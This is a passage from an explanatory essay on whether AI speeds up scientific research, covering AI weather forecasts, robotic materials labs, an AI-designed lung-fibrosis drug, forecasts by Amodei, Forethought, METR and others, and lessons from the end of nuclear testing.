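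Newer AI systems produce dozens of different forecasts for the same day, as physics-based systems have long done. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared the odds that the two kinds of system gave for heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than all 50 of the physics-based system's forecasts. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. Twelve hours before London's record heat of 19 July, all 50 physics-based forecasts were too cool, while the AI systems still gave a substantial chance of temperatures close to the real one.

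A simple statistical correction cut the physics-based system's misses to between 9% and 16%. Much of that gap therefore came from a bias that forecasters already know how to reduce. The AI systems still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

Even this comparison is difficult, because the "true" temperatures came from reconstructions that depend partly on simulation and can inherit its errors. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases in 2022 and ECMWF's operational data contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. AI systems tended to do best when tested against the data they had been trained on. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI systems still did better, but by a smaller margin. The two AI systems missed 50% to 52% of record temperatures at these stations, while the physics-based system missed 62%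 to 63%.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems with the same physics-based system. The AI advantage grew as temperatures went further beyond the old record, but shrank as wind speeds did.

Strong winds in tropical cyclones are also a problem for AI forecasts. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 forecast a storm's position better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared in 2025, but it underestimated the strongest winds. ERA5 also underestimates these winds, and the AI forecasts resembled it even though Google had trained the model further on better data. This suggests that the model inherited the error from ERA5, although Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance doesn't prove it.

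*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that shows a clearer limit. Researchers trained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones, and it could not forecast Category 5 storms. This is compatible with the good results for heat. A temperature that breaks London's record is normal in Madrid, so a global model's training data includes many similar days, whereas the cyclone experiment's training data included no storms of such strength anywhere. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why one AI model predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024. A local record is only a rough guide to how far a forecast extrapolates, because that depends on all of the model's training data.

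### Robot laboratories for new materials

Materials scientists have far less data than weather forecasters and have to make each new sample. In 2023 researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Chemistry World later covered a critique that concluded none of them was new.

The journal published a correction in January 2026. According to Briefly's *Author Correction*, a manual check confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four uncertain. The correction also explained that "new" had meant new to the system that predicted the compounds, not necessarily new to science. The robots had therefore made most of their target compounds, but the results did not show that they had discovered any.

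Some of this confusion comes from the simulations that supply much of the training data. In many real crystals, different elements share the same position at random, but the simulations usually give every atom a fixed place. An AI model can therefore present a known, disordered material as a new, orderly one. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, a preprint from January 2026, found that newer tools still have this problem. It also reports that MatterGen, Microsoft's system for predicting new materials, predicted compounds that were already in its training data. Faster prediction can't fix this, because somebody has to make the material, identify it correctly and check whether chemists already know it.

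Part of the A-Lab team has since built a laboratory for materials that air would damage. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, used it to look for solids that conduct lithium well enough for batteries. AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 used the results of earlier experiments to propose what to make next. One agent looked for odd results, suggested an explanation and designed an experiment to test it. This is a modest form of theorizing, and each new idea led to more experiments.

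The laboratory made 352 samples. One of the first 75 that the agents proposed met the target for both conductivity and purity, compared with four of the last 75. This fourfold increase is based on only five successes. If the agents had not improved at all, at least four of the five would still fall in the last batch about 18% of the time.

Heating was the bottleneck. Each round took an average of 21 hours, and the two furnaces held up to six samples each. Even with both furnaces always full, 352 samples needed almost 26 days of heating. An AI system that needed half as many samples would have halved the heating time, but choosing the recipes instantly would not have shortened it.

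Choosing experiments better does seem to reduce the number needed. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 comparisons from 42 studies and found that choosing experiments automatically typically achieved the same result with about a sixth as many. If 1% of recipes are good, trying them at random takes 69 attempts for an even chance of finding one. A sixfold saving would reduce that to about 12.

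AI probably saves fewer experiments over a skilled chemist than these studies report, because most of them compared it with random choice. Many also looked up the results of finished experiments in a table instead of running new ones. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI will succeed only in combination with chemical knowledge, because data are so scarce and materials are so complicated to make.

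### A drug designed by AI

Drug developers wait much longer for results. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The AI picked the protein the drug acts on, mainly from data on gene activity and published research, and then designed the molecule. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, says the trial may have produced the first peer-reviewed phase 2a result for a drug whose target and molecule both came from generative AI.

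The trial had 71 patients in four groups and lasted 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, according to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of side effects in all the groups. The results are encouraging, but with only about 18 patients per group they are far from proof that the drug works.

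AI saved work before this trial, but it didn't replace the trial. No model could have learned from patients who had taken rentosertib, because there weren't any. For any new drug, the training data lacks what matters most, which is how patients respond to it. Using AI to design a drug also doesn't change how many people must take it to reveal rare side effects. By the same calculation as for the airbags, doctors need to treat nearly 3,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one in 1,000.

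AI could still reduce the number of trials for each successful drug by proposing better candidates. If two candidates in ten succeeded instead of one, companies would need half as many trials to get the same number of new medicines. It is too early to tell whether this is happening. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which reported the rentosertib trial, noted that few AI-designed drugs had reached human trials.

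According to The Rundown AI's *Insilico's AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*, past results give little reason to assume that AI-designed drugs will reliably pass later trials. The article also cites a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expects more and more drug candidates and warns that the system for evaluating them may struggle to keep up. In that case, AI would increase the total number of trials, even if each new medicine needed fewer.

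### AI agreements at the weapons laboratories

The US government has also brought commercial AI into the weapons laboratories. On 30 January 2025, Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported an agreement to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia would share it. OpenAI said it would be used for research in disease prevention, cybersecurity, mathematics and physics, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI strikes a scientific partnership with US National Labs*.

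Los Alamos National Laboratory said that Venado would move to a classified network. On 28 August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that it had moved and that the models were running there to speed up national security research. OpenAI has since described a broader collaboration with the Energy Department, in which scientists try its models on problems from their own fields and report how well the models perform.

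## How much faster could research by AI become?

Forecasts of AI research differ mainly in how much they expect slow experiments to limit its speed. An AI system can read, calculate and plan much faster than a person, but cells still take days to grow and patients still take months to respond to a drug. Some forecasters expect such delays to hold AI researchers back, while others expect simulation and better planning to remove most of the delays.

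### Amodei's forecast

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI system that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026. He wrote that it would still have to wait for experiments and for people to build hardware, so it would not transform the world within days.

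Amodei borrowed his reasoning from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Once thinking is plentiful, something else will limit research. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so a much cleverer physicist might not do much better without a bigger accelerator.

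He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or look inside cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, so he thinks talent matters more than long series of experiments. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

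The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because we know only in hindsight which old observation mattered. Biologists had recorded many other curiosities by then and would have needed experiments to find out which were useful. Amodei made some allowance for this. He was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

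### A 20-year project

How much AI could speed up research depends largely on the physical tests. In a hypothetical 20-year project, the team spends ten years thinking and ten running physical tests.

| What changes | Thinking (years) | Simulated tests (years) | Physical tests (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
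| Simulation at that speed also replaces 80% of the testing | 0.1 | 0.08 | 2 | 2.18 | 9.2 |
| Validating the simulation needs three more years of tests | 0.1 | 0.08 | 5 | 5.18 | 3.9 |

The table assumes that thinking and testing never overlap, that the remaining physical tests run at their old speed, and that the faster thinking is as good as the slower thinking it replaces. It also assumes that the team already has the simulation or can build it instantly.

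In the second row, the tests take up almost the whole project, so making the thinking a million times faster, instead of 100 times, would save only another five weeks. Replacing most of the tests with simulation saves much more time, but only if the simulation is right. The three years of validation more than double the length of the project, but the simulation still saves time overall unless validating it takes more than about eight years.

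A team can also spread validation time across projects. If five similar projects use the same simulation and it needs validating only once, each project's share of the validation time is 0.6 years, and each project takes 2.78 years on average. But the earlier validation applies to a new project only if that project is close enough to the tested cases.

### Can thinking replace tests?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues in detail that physical experiments will not hold AI back for long. In its model, the world would make a century of technological progress in a decade if total research effort grew at least 600-fold in that time. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI systems match human researchers.

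To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a lot of room. However, the extra factor of ten is an assumption, and it helps only if more thinking can make up for missing tests. It can't in the second row of the table, where the tests take ten years however clever the team is.

A formula from AI research shows what the more optimistic assumption looks like. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

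software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

With 100 times as much labour and the same computing power, progress becomes 12.6 times faster. With 10,000 times as much labour, it becomes about 158 times faster. In this formula, more labour always speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns. The 20-year project, however, can never become more than twice as fast without replacing or speeding up tests. Much of the dispute is about which of these two cases a given field resembles. The exponents describe AI software, and there is no reason to expect the same ones in medicine.

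*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers three reasons for optimism. The first is that overall progress is an average, so the world could advance by a century even if particle physics and medicine stood still. This is true, but progress in other fields would do little for a patient waiting for a drug. The second is that AI systems could get more out of old data and use simulations in fields such as biochemistry and materials science. The third is that they could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and designing the best experiments, while people and robots ran more of them.

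*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further. It accepts that speeding up one part of a task doesn't shorten the rest. For example, if a shopper spends two hours of a three-hour trip on horseback, a car ten times as fast shortens the trip only to 1.2 hours. But a researcher, unlike the shopper, can change the slow steps. To an AI system that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, a one-day experiment would seem to last 27 years, so the system would have good reason to look for a quicker test, run several at once or work out the answer from existing data.

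Planning can save a lot of time. Suppose a factory has 16 barrels of a chemical and knows that exactly one is contaminated. A test takes three months, and the staff can test a mixture of samples from several barrels. Testing the barrels one at a time could take almost four years. A better planner starts by testing a mixture from eight barrels and keeps halving the number that could be contaminated, which takes four tests and one year. An even better planner prepares four mixtures at the start, adds samples from each barrel to a different combination of them, and tests all four at the same time, which takes three months. If only the first and third mixtures are contaminated, the contaminated barrel is the one that went into those two and no others.

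No plan can take less than three months, because every plan needs at least one round of tests. The quickest plan is also the most prone to error, because it assumes that only one barrel is contaminated. If two are, the four results can point to a third barrel that is clean. A slower team that tested the barrels separately would discover that the assumption was wrong.

The companion's best example of learning without new tests is Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers tested it during an eclipse in 1919, but careful thinkers could have accepted it earlier because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. The match was such good evidence because the theory achieved it without any adjustable number. The weapons laboratories were in a worse position with the energy balance problem, which they could not solve from old test records alone.

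Its other main example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. People can remove a bottleneck when they work on it, but this one took them more than a decade, and part of the solution was new machines.

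### Mathematics and software

Mathematicians don't have to wait for physical experiments. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, so the reasoning and the testing can both speed up. If all the tests in the 20-year project were digital, and both the reasoning and the tests ran 100 times faster, the project would take about ten weeks.

AI has already solved open problems in mathematics, and theoretical physicists have seen similar progress. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. In September, the best AI models could solve about 60% of them. By the time the organisers had finished the full set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%. But these problems had known answers, and physicists still need measurements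 to find out whether a new theory describes the real world.

Software developers can run a program thousands of times, change it and run it again. They therefore tend to release imperfect programs and fix what breaks, while the builders of a space probe spend years getting it right before launch. But a digital test is only as good as its match with the program's real use. A program that controls an aeroplane can pass every test on a computer and still need to be tested in a real aeroplane.

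### AI research

AI researchers also run digital experiments, but theirs can occupy large numbers of expensive computers. To save money, they test an idea on small models first and use the results to forecast how a large one will perform. For example, a small model might get 40% of questions wrong, one with ten times the computing power 32%, and one with 100 times the computing power 25.6%. Each tenfold increase has cut the error rate by a fifth, so the researchers forecast an error rate of about 20.5% with 1,000 times the computing power.

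This is extrapolation, which works better here than in many fields because performance on established tests often improves smoothly. But the forecast gives only an average, so it doesn't show which questions the large model will get right or what else it will be able to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that larger training runs often produce new abilities in surprising ways. Developers can then examine the finished model, which amounts to a whole-system test, something weapons designers have not been able to run since 1992.

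METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

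The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included in the comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the investigators' judgement, much as they do with the annual assessment of nuclear weapons.

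Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. By the formula above, doubling the labour alone makes progress 1.46 times faster, and doubling the computing power as well makes it twice as fast. After allowing for such purchases, Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation, but that does not rule out faster growth in the power used for experiments. Separating AI's contribution from that of computing power is important for forecasts, because a company can copy an AI researcher in moments but has to wait for more chips to be made.

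AI systems working alone have done much less well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computer time on experiments but achieved at most 15% of the human technique's improvement. The agents evidently lacked good ideas or good judgement, and thinking faster would not necessarily have supplied either. This early result, based on a single technique, doesn't contradict METR's finding, because AI can speed up a human team without being able to replace it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly.

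The boldest forecasts assume that each gain in speed brings the next one sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. For example, if AI research already ran at twice its old pace and every further year's worth of progress doubled the pace again, the next year's worth would take six months, the one after that would take three, and ten years' worth would fit into twelve months.

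If each step also needs one month of computing that nothing can shorten, the same ten years' worth of progress takes about 22 months. Progress can no longer accelerate without limit, because no step can take less than a month, but it is still more than five times as fast as before. Anyone who argues that a bottleneck will make progress slow therefore has to say how long the delay is.

### Biology and engineering

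Laboratory scientists already have more ideas than they can test. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Both figures may be too high for scientists in general, because the survey recruited through online panels and probably attracted frequent users of AI.

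The same scientists reported saving about seven hours a week, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). In a 40-hour week, that makes a scientist about 1.2 times as fast, far short of 100 times. Checking the AI's work uses up some of the gain, and 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. To check a predicted protein, a biologist may have to make it and test it in a living system.

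Robots can do only part of this work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and robotic laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

Clinical trials involve people, so they are slower still. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, because doctors need a huge trial to detect a small benefit. Other things being equal, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. But a strong benefit doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks that with AI, a total of about one year could become normal. He also hopes that better simulations and laboratory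 models will reduce the number of failed trials.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They criticise technology leaders, including Amodei, for predicting a compressed century while ignoring these human and organisational obstacles. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose list of limits includes laws and institutions. The larger disagreement is over what happens next, as Amodei expects AI to find more and more ways round the obstacles, while Kapoor and colleagues want people to start changing the institutions now. In medicine, for instance, they ask what prevents regulators from accepting more tests done on computers.

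Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote in their first trial of open-ended research.

Regulators have reason to be careful about replacing trials. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool performed well in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

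Engineers also have to build things. In a separate analysis, Forethought argues that some technologies may not speed up until the physical infrastructure for experiments has expanded greatly. If the 20-year project also needs a factory that takes four years to build, the original project would take 24 years, and the version with faster thinking and a validated simulation would take 9.18. The speed-up falls from 3.9 to 2.6, although the AI is just as capable. Robots might eventually build the factory faster, but they would have to be manufactured first.

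### Applying the nuclear record

These forecasts aren't based on what happened after the United States stopped nuclear testing, so judging them by that history requires an inference from a single unusual programme.

The weapons laboratories had a large advantage over most AI systems doing research in a new field. They had conducted more than 1,000 tests before they needed a substitute for testing, so they had already done much of the validation in the last row of the table. They were also mostly maintaining weapons that they had tested. An AI system that invents a new kind of engine would start with no data on how that engine behaves. It would have to collect some, or keep its design close to engines that people had already run.

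Even with these advantages, the replacement took decades. AI might not need as long, because some of the delay came from human thinking and programming. For example, physicists didn't publish a detailed simulation of one March 2012 fusion shot until 2016. AI could probably have shortened that wait, and it could have helped the laboratories rewrite their old programs for the new computers.

Other delays had little to do with how fast anyone thought. At Livermore's laser, a researcher who thought 10,000 times faster would still get only about ten full-scale fusion results a year. Better planning might have made those results much more informative and brought ignition years earlier, but nobody can tell from the record how many of the failed shots it could have prevented.

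Miller says factory capacity is the main bottleneck in the American weapons programme, and that the lack of nuclear tests isn't a contributing factor. The factories are slow to respond and can't handle several problems at once. He was arguing against a return to testing, so he had a motive to blame something else, but the long delays in building new plants support him. If he is right, the country could replace its tests with simulation and still take many years to deliver a weapon.

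Miller contrasts this with 1974, when his group needed only about four months to replace the failed B77 design and test the new one. He credits the organisation around the designers. People at every level agreed the work was important. The government, the laboratory and the factories worked as partners, and the people responsible for a decision had the authority to make it. They took sensible risks and already had factories and suitable tools. This is one man's memory of a success, and other projects of the time may have gone worse, but it shows that a project can include a physical test and still be fast.

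The two-year disagreement over fire extinguishers for the Scorpius tunnels also supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that organisations often determine how fast research moves. An AI system could have drawn up the possible designs in an afternoon, but the officials would still have had to agree on one.
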